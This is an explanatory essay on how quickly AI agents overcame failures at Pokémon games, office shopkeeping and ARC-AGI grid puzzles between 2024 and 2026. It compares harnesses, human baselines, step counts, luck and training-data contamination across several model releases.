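# How fast AI agents stopped failing at Pokémon, shopkeeping and visual puzzles, 2024 to 2026

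## The failures and how their closing can be measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2025 the best of them performed like medal winners in contests for gifted students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model scored 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports a similar result in programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 scored 395.64 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where gold began at about 360, though o3 took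 the test after the event.

In the same period such models failed at tasks that require no expertise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 80.0 percent on a selective American high-school mathematics exam, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*. That score slightly overstates what the released product could do, because it came from sampling many lines of reasoning in parallel, a method the product lacked. But the same model wandered for days in an early cave of the children's video game Pokémon Red, in which its predecessor Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the first house, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it ran a small office shop and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.9 percent on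 grid puzzles that members of the public solve, and treats any score under 5 percent as noise.

### The game, the shop and the puzzles

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game. The player guides a boy through towns, forests and caves, catching creatures and training them to fight those of other trainers. Eight of these trainers, the Gym Leaders, each give a badge when beaten, and a player with all eight badges can go on to the final battles. Fights are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The player has to find the way, remember which doors and people have already led nowhere, and work out that progress in one place depends on a character in another. David Hershey, who built Anthropic's version of the test, wanted to see how Claude copes with work that lasts "over a very long period of time", as he put it in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. Julian Togelius,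 who studies AI and games, says in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model must first work out what the pixels on the screen mean.

The shop is a vending machine or a fridge full of snacks. A model starts with some money, finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays for restocking, and its result is the money it ends up with. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, runs the shop entirely in software, with a second AI agent simulating the physical chores. In a real shop at the Anthropic office, Andon Labs employees filled the fridge for an hourly fee, and customers sent the model requests and complaints over the chat service Slack. Few of the decisions are difficult on their own. Models run into trouble because they have to make them consistently for weeks, and earlier spending leaves less money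 for later decisions.

The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI, a series that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, designs it to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and has two attempts to produce the right output for a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes around it and fit each into the matching hole. The puzzles require only basics such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist, not language or schooling.

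These failures may not have one common cause. The game and the shop last for thousands of decisions, so an early error can spoil everything after it. A grid puzzle takes minutes and fits on a page, like an olympiad problem, but it is difficult because nobody can have practised its particular rule. A model might get better at long tasks and stay poor at new ones, or the other way round.

### Models, agents and harnesses

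A *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and images and produces text. An *agent* is a model working on a task over many turns, planning and acting without a person directing each move. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. For Pokémon, Hershey's harness gave the model screenshots with an overlay to make the map legible, a way to press buttons, a place to store notes, and access to parts of the game's memory in case the model misread the picture. For the office shop, the harness provided web search, email, a notebook and control over prices. An agent's score therefore measures "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it.

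A *step* is one turn in which the model reasons and acts. In Claude's Pokémon games, a step was typically a paragraph of reasoning followed by one or a few button presses. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay from early 2025, estimates that 10,000 steps took about forty hours, or about fourteen seconds per step. A different harness may let a model walk across a whole town in one step, so step counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable. A *run* is one model's attempt at a task from start to finish.

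The *context window* is the amount of text a model can process at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A month of shopkeeping or a long video game overflows it, so the agent writes notes and relies on them in later steps. A false note can therefore misdirect the agent long after the events behind it have left the window. Context windows have grown. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and a million for the models available in November 2026.

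The main releases that recur in later sections are these.

| Line | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 3.5 Sonnet (20 June; upgraded 22 October) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 February); Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (22 May); Opus 4.1 (5 August); Sonnet 4.5 (29 September); Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February); Sonnet 4.6 (17 February); Opus 4.7 (16 April); Opus 4.8 (28 May); Fable 5 (9 June); Opus 5 (24 July); Fable 5.1 (1 September); Fable 5.2 (November) |
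| GPT and o-series (OpenAI) | o3 preview (December, not public) | o3 (public by May); GPT-5 (7 August); GPT-5.1 (12 November); GPT-5.2 (11 December) | GPT-5.4 (5 March); GPT-5.5 (23 April); GPT-5.6 (mid-year); GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| Gemini (Google) | – | 2.5 Pro (March); 3 Pro (November) | 3.1 Pro (by April) |

A *model generation* is a new public release in one of these lines. It is a poor unit of time. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the five Opus models from 4.5 to 5 came out six to eleven weeks apart, so a failure that lasted "three more generations" may have lasted half a year.

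### What counts as closure

*Closure* is the point at which a model first does what people ordinarily manage on a task, under stated conditions. One condition is the software the model is given, since finishing Pokémon Red with a tool that reads the game's memory is a different achievement from finishing it from the screen alone. The conditions also include the number of tries, the money spent and the version of the test.

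Estimating when models will match people on a test requires the best model's score *s*, the score's yearly rise *r* and the human baseline *h*. At a constant pace, the time left is (*h* − *s*) / *r* years. Suppose the best model scores 60 out of 100 on each of two tests. On the first, the best score a year earlier was 20 and people average 70, so the time left is three months. On the second, the best score a year earlier was 55 and people average 95, so the time left is seven years. The second gap would take 28 times as long to close, even though the scores are equal and the gap is only 3.5 times as large.

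The formula is crude. Scores with a fixed maximum tend to flatten as they near it, and at *saturation* the best models all score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better. Shop profits have no maximum, so without a human's profit for comparison, nobody can say whether a given sum is good shopkeeping.

The *human baseline* is often the least reliable of the three numbers. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues measured it in sessions with 407 people, but their data support more than one baseline. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, which suggests a baseline of 100 percent, but only 75 percent of individual attempts succeeded. A model that scores 70 percent is 30 points below the first baseline and 5 points below the second.

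Pokémon has no comparable measurement. The essay on Claude's early games says an average person needs 26 hours. Commenters objected that this figure comes from a website where players log their times, so it leaves out everyone who gave up and over-represents keen gamers. One of them recalled being stuck in the opening room at eight or nine, because the player can leave only by standing on a carpet and pressing down. The objection weakens the 26-hour figure but does much less to explain why Claude spent days in one cave. The essay's author replied that even a small child who keeps at it will start trying something else. The first office shop had an even looser baseline, Anthropic's judgment that it would not hire such a manager.

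### Two readings and what they predict

On the *transient-gap reading*, these failures come from fixable shortcomings and disappear within a few model generations. Anthropic took roughly this view of its own loss-making shop, where it saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of the mistakes, some through better tools and instructions and others as models improved generally.

On the *persistent-limit reading*, the failures show that models lack a general ability, and they return in new forms after each test is passed. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in Willison (2025), presented the grid puzzles as a way to expose gaps that building larger models alone does not close, and ARC Prize (2025) concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "still needs new ideas". Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes the missing ability as using very little information to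 adapt to a highly novel situation. A commenter on *On getting unstuck*, an essay about Claude's Pokémon games, suspects "some unusual deficiency" that leaves the model worse at such problems than most small children.

The disagreement matters for *timelines*, the forecasts of when AI will be able to do most of the work people do. According to the early Pokémon essay, AGI within two years would probably require some new paradigm. That conclusion doesn't follow if the failures are ordinary engineering gaps.

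Scores on the original tests should rise under either reading, so a rise can't show which one is right. Hershey conceded that Claude might get slightly better and beat the game, after which the test would be of little interest. The two readings do lead to different predictions for four other kinds of evidence. In the table, the *ceiling* is the best a model can do on a task, and the *floor* is the level it can be relied on to reach every time.

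| Evidence | Transient-gap reading | Persistent-limit reading |
|---|---|---|
| The same test with less help | Newer models hold their results as the harness gets thinner | Results fall back when the harness stops making up for the missing ability |
| Fresh variants of the test | Scores start high, or catch up faster than they did on the original | Scores drop close to the bottom again with each variant |
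| Real-world versions of the task | Gains in simulation carry over after a short delay | Gains stay mostly in simulation |
| Reliability over repeated tries | The floor rises soon after the ceiling | The ceiling rises and the floor stays low |

Removing some kinds of help is more informative than removing others. People who play Pokémon can already see the screen clearly and remember what they did yesterday, so a sharper image or a notebook may only give a model abilities that people already have. A program that plots the route does part of the task. Hershey could have scripted the whole path through the game, but he says that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions. A result that holds without the route planner is much better evidence for the transient-gap reading than one that depends on it.

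Developers can tune a system to a known test, sometimes without meaning to. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions on the same 100 hidden puzzles returned about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the puzzles. A fresh variant of a test removes that advantage, but it may also be harder for everyone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first test in the series and about 300 seconds for one from the second, so a drop in model scores between those two would not by itself show that the models lack an ability. The same caution applies to *AutoVend* (2026), a shop test that replaces the single vending machine with a network of them and charges for every restocking visit. A fair comparison requires testing people, or at least applying some fixed standard, on the new version as well.

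Real-world versions are the closest to what the forecasts are about, but they are also the least controlled. Anthropic's employees tried to make their shopkeeper misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, which few ordinary customers would do. They also talked it into giving discounts, a weakness that a simulation without such customers would have missed. A real shop usually gives only one run, under conditions nobody can repeat, so chance may explain much of a good or bad month.

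Reliability, at least, can be quantified. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. A model that succeeds on 75 percent of its tries has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42 percent chance of succeeding all three times. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect or fairly unreliable, depending on which figure its developer reports.

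An average score also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. A model that scores 50 percent may have an even chance on every task, or it may always solve half the tasks and never the rest. With three tries at each task, the first model would on average succeed every time on 12.5 percent of tasks, and the second on 50 percent. The first model is inconsistent, while the second lacks something that half the tasks require, which is closer to what the persistent-limit reading describes. Telling them apart requires repeated runs, which are scarce for long games. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* concedes that a playthrough lacks "all the niceties of statistical power" but still considers it useful evidence.

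## Livestreamed Pokémon runs

In February 2025, a Twitch stream began showing Claude playing Pokémon Red, with the model's reasoning beside the game. Other developers soon set up streams for Gemini and OpenAI's models. These streams provide a long public record of language models attempting one task, but the harnesses differed between projects and the developers kept changing them.

### The first runs and the first wins

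Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was in the game's second town after 14,000 steps, according to an Anthropic comparison cited in the blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would act on a wrong guess for hours, whereas earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever". In the trial that Anthropic published at its launch, 3.7 Sonnet beat the third Gym Leader after about 35,000 actions. It did worse on the public stream, where it spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon, the early cave. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continuously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* found it still far from the end of the game. When Hershey gave up on one public run, the model had used more than 200,000 actions and had the same three badges as in the launch trial.

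Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to finish. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming it playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) records that it became champion on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang was still building the harness during that run and added tools when problems arose. He then finalized the harness, switched to a newer version of the model and started again on 22 May. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long. The number of steps fell further, from 106,505 to 36,801, so the average step took about 40 seconds instead of 27. Both the model and the harness had changed, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each.

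Gemini had a good deal of help from Zhang's harness, which turned the screen into text using data from the game's memory, drew a map that filled in as Gemini explored, and let the model call on separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. In the stream's description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks viewers not to treat it as a benchmark. He also admits to giving one specific hint in the first run, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

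OpenAI's models were faster again. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 finished Red in 18,184 steps over more than 15 days, and GPT-5 in 6,470 steps over about seven. By the end of 2025 the Gemini and GPT streams had moved on to Pokémon Crystal, a sequel with roughly twice as much to do. GPT-5.1 finished it in 108 hours. Zhang also compared two Gemini models on Crystal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took 17 days to win all sixteen badges and beat the game's hidden last opponent, by which time Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges.

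| Model | Game | End of run | Steps | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | spring 2025 | over 200,000 | – | three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harness still changing | Blue | 2 May 2025 | 106,505 | 813 hours | finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed harness | Blue | June 2025 | 36,801 | 406.5 hours | finished |
| o3 | Red | mid-2025 | 18,184 | over 15 days | finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | 6,470 | about 7 days | finished |
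| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | late 2025 | 9,454 | 108 hours | finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | late 2025 | – | 17 days | finished |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | February 2026 | about 230,000 | – | eight badges, stuck in the last cave |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | April 2026 | about 30,000 to the last cave | – | eight badges, stuck in the last cave |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | – | – | finished |

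A child needs perhaps 20 to 40 hours to finish Red or Blue, a range that includes the disputed 26-hour average. Gemini's first run therefore took 20 to 40 times as long as a child, its second 10 to 20 times, and GPT-5's run four to eight times. For GPT-5.1 in Crystal, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* puts the ratio at about three. That is a large improvement for seven months, although part of it comes from harness design. The ratios also depend on computing speed as well as skill. The models spend much of their time reasoning between button presses, so faster servers would lower the ratios even if the models played no better.

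Later completions are weaker evidence of progress than their number suggests. In June 2026 Anthropic showed Claude Fable 5 finishing FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that a system called Jev finished Red in under a week in September. Jev picks from a list of choices and is not a language model. Claude Opus 5 advised it when it got stuck, so its win is poor evidence of what either system can do alone.

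By the autumn of 2026, speed had become a more informative measure than completion. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames that pass before a model wins the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 took 283,474 and xAI's Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The Chinese model Kimi K3 never reached the second route. The human record is about 40,435 frames. At the Game Boy's 60 frames a second, Opus 5 took about 45 minutes and the record holder about 11. An ordinary player would also be much slower than the record, so the fourfold gap is weak evidence that Opus 5 plays worse than a child.

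### Claude's long stall and quick finish

Claude's stream is the most useful one for comparing model generations, because Hershey kept the harness fairly simple and mostly left the model alone. On 22 May 2025 he relaunched it with the new Claude 4 models during a talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*. Over the following months Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further into the story than 3.7 Sonnet had, though they reached the sticking points sooner. They got stuck in two places. One was the Team Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement with floor tiles that send the player spinning in fixed directions. The other was the gym of Erika, the fourth Gym Leader, which stands behind a small tree that the player has to cut down.

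Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got past both. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, or roughly six hours. It kept better notes than its predecessors and followed them, so it could usually repeat a route it had written down. It still spent about 8,000 steps, or four days, circling Erika's gym and trying to cut through the roof. It then left for the Rocket Hideout, where it spent 9,000 steps stuck at one spot. It kept heading right, towards its goal, but the only way forward was by the arrows to its left. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost immediately.

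The rest of the run was very uneven. Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, and then spent just over 50,000 steps inside it. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, an essay by long-time viewers of the stream, traces the delay to the Card Key that opens the tower's doors. The key lies on the floor of an out-of-the-way room, and Opus 4.5 treated things on the floor as worthless. It searched the tower repeatedly for weeks, then picked up the key on one visit for no apparent reason.

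Viewers had dreaded the Safari Zone, a maze that limits how far a player can walk, but Opus 4.5 got through it in only 8,000 steps. It walked past a set of gold teeth there that a player has to trade for Strength, the ability to push boulders. When it returned for them much later, it found them quickly from its notes. Between the two visits, it explored the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not work out which switch did what, wrote its mistakes into its notes, and took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed. The tower and the mansion together account for about 70 percent of the 230,000 steps it had used by late January.

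Opus 4.6 took over in February 2026 and reached Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had needed at least 199,000. Opus 4.6 was still in the cave when Opus 4.7 replaced it. Opus 4.7 won the game in May, roughly when forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected. It needed a couple of attempts to beat the last opponents, and bought healing items after a narrow loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not done this in its second run, when it needed seven attempts at the same battles.

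Four new models in a row made no progress in the story over about nine months, which by October 2025 was good reason to see a lasting limit. Three models then finished it within about six months. Yet the viewers who watched Opus 4.7 win did not think it was much more intelligent than 4.5 or 4.6. The game is a series of obstacles, and a player stuck at one can't show that it could handle the later ones. Small improvements can therefore leave the result unchanged for months, until a model gains the last skill it needs to finish. So neither the stall nor the finish is a good measure of how fast the models were improving in between.

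### The switch in Victory Road

Barriers block the way through Victory Road, and each one opens when the player pushes a boulder onto a floor switch. The player can't pull boulders, so a careless push may leave one stuck against a wall until the player resets the room. Each switch looks like a circle on an otherwise plain floor. Most people would guess that the boulder belongs there, then plan the pushes backwards from that spot.

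Opus 4.6 solved the first of these puzzles by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, without any such guess. The number of moves this takes grows quickly, because the later rooms have more tiles to try and a wrong push can mean starting again. After enough failures, the model's reasoning began to include doubts that there was a switch.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the failure to poor vision. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switch, but Opus 4.7 could. Since 4.7 did not play better than 4.6 in every respect, vision seems to be the difference that mattered. Gemini's history fits this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro also read the Game Boy screen badly, but its harness supplied the layout as text. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game. It got through Victory Road using that text and the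 boulder-puzzle helper.

One viewer objects in the comments that Opus 4.6, and probably 4.5, did see the tile. In its reasoning, the model often described the tile as looking different, and sometimes as a possible switch. More often it took the tile for an item or, after ruling that out, for decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. It also rarely planned to find the target before moving the boulder. When it did, it tended to get sidetracked by a ladder or go back to bumping into walls in search of hidden doors.

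The viewer's account explains more of what happened elsewhere in the game. In Silph Co., the harness put a small text label on every item and character, so blurry vision alone can't explain why Opus 4.5 ignored the Card Key for weeks. At Erika's gym, the model walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after it had stopped looking for a path. What the model was looking for affected what it reported seeing. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares this to the experiment in which people watching a basketball game miss a man in a gorilla suit.

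Still, better vision seems to have been enough to get Claude through. The most plausible explanation is that poor vision made the switch easy to dismiss, and weak memory and strategy then turned a small mistake into months of being stuck. A child playing on a smudged screen would probably have tried the odd-looking tile within an hour. Opus 4.7 had better vision but not much better strategy. In one room, its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, yet it took nearly a day to decide to push the boulder left.

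This only partly supports the transient-gap reading. Better vision in an ordinary model release removed the obstacle, without requiring a new kind of system. But the weakness in spatial reasoning remained, even though it was no longer decisive in this game.

### What changed in Claude's harness

Hershey changed the harness between models, giving the model more help in some ways and less in others, which makes Claude's win less clear evidence of progress.

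| Change | Introduced | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels marking spinning tiles as obstacles, and screenshots taken only after the spinning stops | for Opus 4.5 | made the Rocket Hideout easier |
| Support for Surf, the ability to cross water | for Opus 4.5 | necessary for the later game |
| Removal of prompts written for particular situations | for Opus 4.5 | less help |
| A tool for zooming in on part of the screen | for Opus 4.7 | small, since 4.7 saw the switches without it |
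| A store for screenshots | for Opus 4.7 | some extra visual memory |
| Repeated presses of the A button in menus and dialogue | for Opus 4.7 | fewer steps, more room in the context window |
| Longer sequences of button presses in one step | by Opus 4.7 | fewer steps, more room for error |
| Removal of a second Claude that criticised the player's decisions | by Opus 4.7 | less help |
| Removal of visual hints, general advice and limits on the memory files | by Opus 4.7 | less help |

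The zoom tool seems to have been added in response to the trouble in Victory Road. It turned out to be unnecessary there, but it did help Opus 4.7 read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout. The saved screenshots helped at least once, when the model had walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, and used an old screenshot to work out which building it was. The viewers who wrote the essay doubt that either tool decided the result. Removing the critic, which was meant to stop the main model from getting stuck, probably made the game harder. On balance, Opus 4.7 seems to have won with no more help than 4.6 had, but nobody has run 4.6 on the newer harness to check.

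Longer button sequences are a bigger problem, because they make step counts hard to compare even within Claude's own stream. One commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspects that Opus 4.7 took more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even where its step count was lower. Opus 4.7 also jumped between places more often. It went to get Flash, which lights up a dark tunnel for human players, although the harness already showed Claude which tiles it could walk on.

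Queuing button presses lowers the step count, and it could also have improved the model's play. Each step adds text to the context window, and random battles in Victory Road use up many steps. With fewer steps per battle, more of the model's recent attempts with the boulder stay in the window. Queuing could have hurt an older model, however. Hershey had originally limited the number of presses to prevent mistakes. A model that reads the screen poorly can walk a long way in the wrong direction if it queues ten presses before checking the screen again.

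Comparisons between streams are even less reliable. GPT-5's steps lasted about a minute and a half on average, several times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so its 6,470 steps don't show that it played 30 times as efficiently as a model that used 200,000.

### Luck and memorised walkthroughs

Each entry in the table above is a single run, and chance plays a large part when a model escapes an obstacle by stumbling on the answer, as Opus 4.5 did with the Card Key. If a stuck model had the same small chance of escaping at every step, and the average wait were 50,000 steps, one run in ten would escape within about 5,300 steps and one in ten would still be stuck after 115,000. A single wait of 50,000 steps could therefore come from models of widely different ability.

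Luck is a less plausible explanation for Opus 4.6's quick trip to Victory Road. If Opus 4.5's waits in the tower and the mansion were typical for a model of its ability, another model of that ability would have only about a 6 percent chance of getting through both places within 30,000 steps, even if the rest of the game took no steps. This estimate is rough because it treats a single wait in each place as the average and assumes that escapes are pure chance, but it suggests that Opus 4.6 had improved on Opus 4.5.

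Opus 4.7's win involved one known piece of luck. When earlier Claude models got confused in a cave, they often used Dig, a move that takes the player outside, and lost their progress on the puzzles there. Opus 4.7 found Dig when none of its creatures could learn it, and later threw it away to make space. Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. One calls Dig "kryptonite" for Claude. Another points out that Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved some of them several times, so Dig would probably have slowed it down without preventing the win. The second view has better support, because the repeated solutions are on record.

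A single completion shows that the model can finish the game under those conditions. That was worth knowing in May 2026, when no Claude model had yet done it on this stream. It doesn't show how often the same model would finish or how long a typical attempt would take. Repeating the run would answer both questions, but each run takes weeks and a lot of computing.

The models' training data also covered the game, which complicates the results. Pokémon Red is nearly thirty years old, and there are many walkthroughs online. Gemini's first run got past Cerulean City, where Claude had stalled, because the model had learned in training that the way out was behind a tree on the east side. In Zhang's harness, a second copy of Gemini wrote a "walkthrough" every 25 turns, entirely from its training. Later Claude models recalled the order of events and roughly where dungeon exits and important items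 were. During the blogger's replication of the vision-only test, Fable 5 wrote down the item name "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the name appeared in the game.

Such knowledge gives a model an advantage over a child playing for the first time without a guide. Knowing the story also makes it much easier to work out where to go next over many hours, which weakens the test where it was supposed to be strongest. The individual puzzles are less affected, because viewers saw little sign that any model had memorised their solutions, and knowing that a boulder belongs on a switch did not help Opus 4.6 recognise one.

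The models' general knowledge of Pokémon sometimes misled them, and playing well partly meant relying on the screen when the two conflicted. Every model the viewers watched at first mistook the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for a shop, because in later games the centers have red roofs and the shops blue ones, while in this version everything in Cerulean is blue. *Gemini 2.5* reports that telling the model to act like someone completely new to the game plausibly reduced its false beliefs in the second run.

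One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game after all the publicity. Another replied that the company would probably have done so sooner, and that the improvement was of the same kind as earlier ones. The run is consistent with that reply, since a model trained heavily on Pokémon Red probably wouldn't mistake a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt and leave without trying its key, as Opus 4.7 did.

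## Pokémon tests that separate the model from its help

On the livestreams, the model and its harness usually changed together, so a faster win could come from either one. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing the model in a fixed harness, or by keeping the model and taking away help. Academics and hobbyists have tried both since early 2025, though mostly on the first few hours of a game.

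### What each kind of help replaces

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares Pokémon systems by the information the model gets about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback on its decisions, and any extra training. None of the well-known streams used extra training. The other four categories cover the following kinds of help.

| Help | What the model gets | What a person does instead |
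|---|---|---|
| Text from the game's memory | the name of the current place, the health of its team | recognises the town and reads the menus |
| Overlay or text map | which nearby tiles are walls, paths or people | looks at the screen |
| Record of explored ground | a map that fills in, or marks on visited tiles | remembers having been there |
| Pathfinding | a route to a chosen tile | plans a way around obstacles |
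| Battle calculator | which attacks work best and how much damage they do | learns by trial and error |
| Helper agents | a second copy of the model that solves puzzles, plans battles or criticises the play | works out the puzzle, or notices being stuck |
| Notes and summaries | text that survives when the context window fills up | remembers yesterday's session |

In the spring of 2025 an anonymous programmer added several of these to a basic harness that Hershey had released, and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on it. The resulting *Research Notes* describe the models' poor vision. They kept trying to walk through walls and tables when they had no overlay. They also made up the name of the current town if no text label gave it, and even with the label they sometimes argued that it must be wrong.

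Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Permanent labels on the map let the model find the Pokémon Center again, but a wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions. The critic got models out of loops but occasionally adopted the main model's mistake. Marks on visited tiles helped little until the programmer told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying the next. Asking the models to draw their own maps probably did more harm than good.

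Karten, Grigsby and colleagues had similar trouble with Pokémon wikis. Their agent found contradictory advice, or advice for a different version of the game, so they left the wikis out. Adding features to a harness therefore doesn't always help, and a list of those features is a poor guide to how much the harness contributed to a result.

Labels such as "vision-only" are also an unreliable guide to what the model receives. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots. Another never passed the screenshot to the model.

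### Different models on the same harness

*Research Notes* ran Gemini, Claude and o3 on nearly identical harnesses at a time when Gemini's stream was well ahead of Claude's. Its programmer was not convinced that Gemini played better. Claude was the worst at reading the screen but dropped mistaken beliefs most readily. Only o3 ever went straight to the stairs in the opening room, and only once. It also took about 800 actions, costing around $100, under the mistaken belief that it had found a Pokémon Center. The runs were short and informal, and the harness kept changing, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. Still, they suggest that much of Gemini's lead on the streams came from its harness.

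*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, gave twelve models the same setup for Pokémon Red and three tries each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, 38.9. The other eight, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored zero. The choice of model therefore made a large difference when all had equal help. The models received the game as text, so the test is a weak measure of how well they interpret images. Adding screenshots left Gemini's score unchanged and raised GPT-4o's by less than three points, which is within the variation between tries.

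The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, was designed to make such comparisons fair. More than 100 teams took part. Its Speedrunning Track covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a 2004 game, up to the first Gym Leader. Progress is measured by 15 milestones, and the game keeps running while the model chooses its next action. Unlike the streams, the track has a measured human baseline. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

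The organisers ran five models on their own harness, which included pathfinding and helper agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether a goal had been met. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. GPT-5.2 was slower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Time is an unfair measure of skill because a small, fast model spends less time thinking. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions.

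The spread in Claude's run times matters more than its rank. With the same model and harness, the slowest run took more than three times as long as the fastest, over a small part of one game. A threefold difference between two single streamed runs could therefore be luck.

Teams in the competition could build what they liked. Of 22 valid entries, six reached and beat the Gym Leader. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes. It had a language model break the task into smaller goals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them through practice. The fastest entry in which a language model played the game took 1 hour 29 minutes, seven minutes longer than the average person. By late 2025, a language model with well-designed help could nearly match ordinary players on this part of the game, while a model using the organisers' harness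 was still an hour behind.

The competition's Battling Track consists only of battles, against opponents whose teams are partly hidden. Programs that learned from millions of battles, or that searched through possible moves, beat the language models. Some language models lost because they ran out of time, so the organisers later added a league with more time. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues compared the battle results of 16 language models with their scores on other tests. Two underlying factors explain 91 percent of the variation in the models' ordinary benchmark scores, but only 27 percent of the variation in their battle results. Gains in mathematics or coding are therefore weak evidence that a new model will battle better.

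### Taking the help away

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, May 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s with almost no help, giving them only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. The best model completed 0.48 percent of the games, or 1.6 percent in a version that paused each game while waiting for the model's next action. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues also found that models without a harness got through about 0 percent of their Emerald route. Ready-made coding agents such as Claude Code did poorly too, even with tools for the game, because they lost track of what they had already done. The full-game wins of 2025 thus depended heavily on help.

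The closest later comparison is *SpeedrunBench*, from October 2026, in which three models won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, playing from screenshots. All three used OpenCode, a general coding harness roughly like the kind that had failed on Emerald a year earlier. The comparison is inexact because the games differ, but going from almost no progress to winning a badge is a large improvement.

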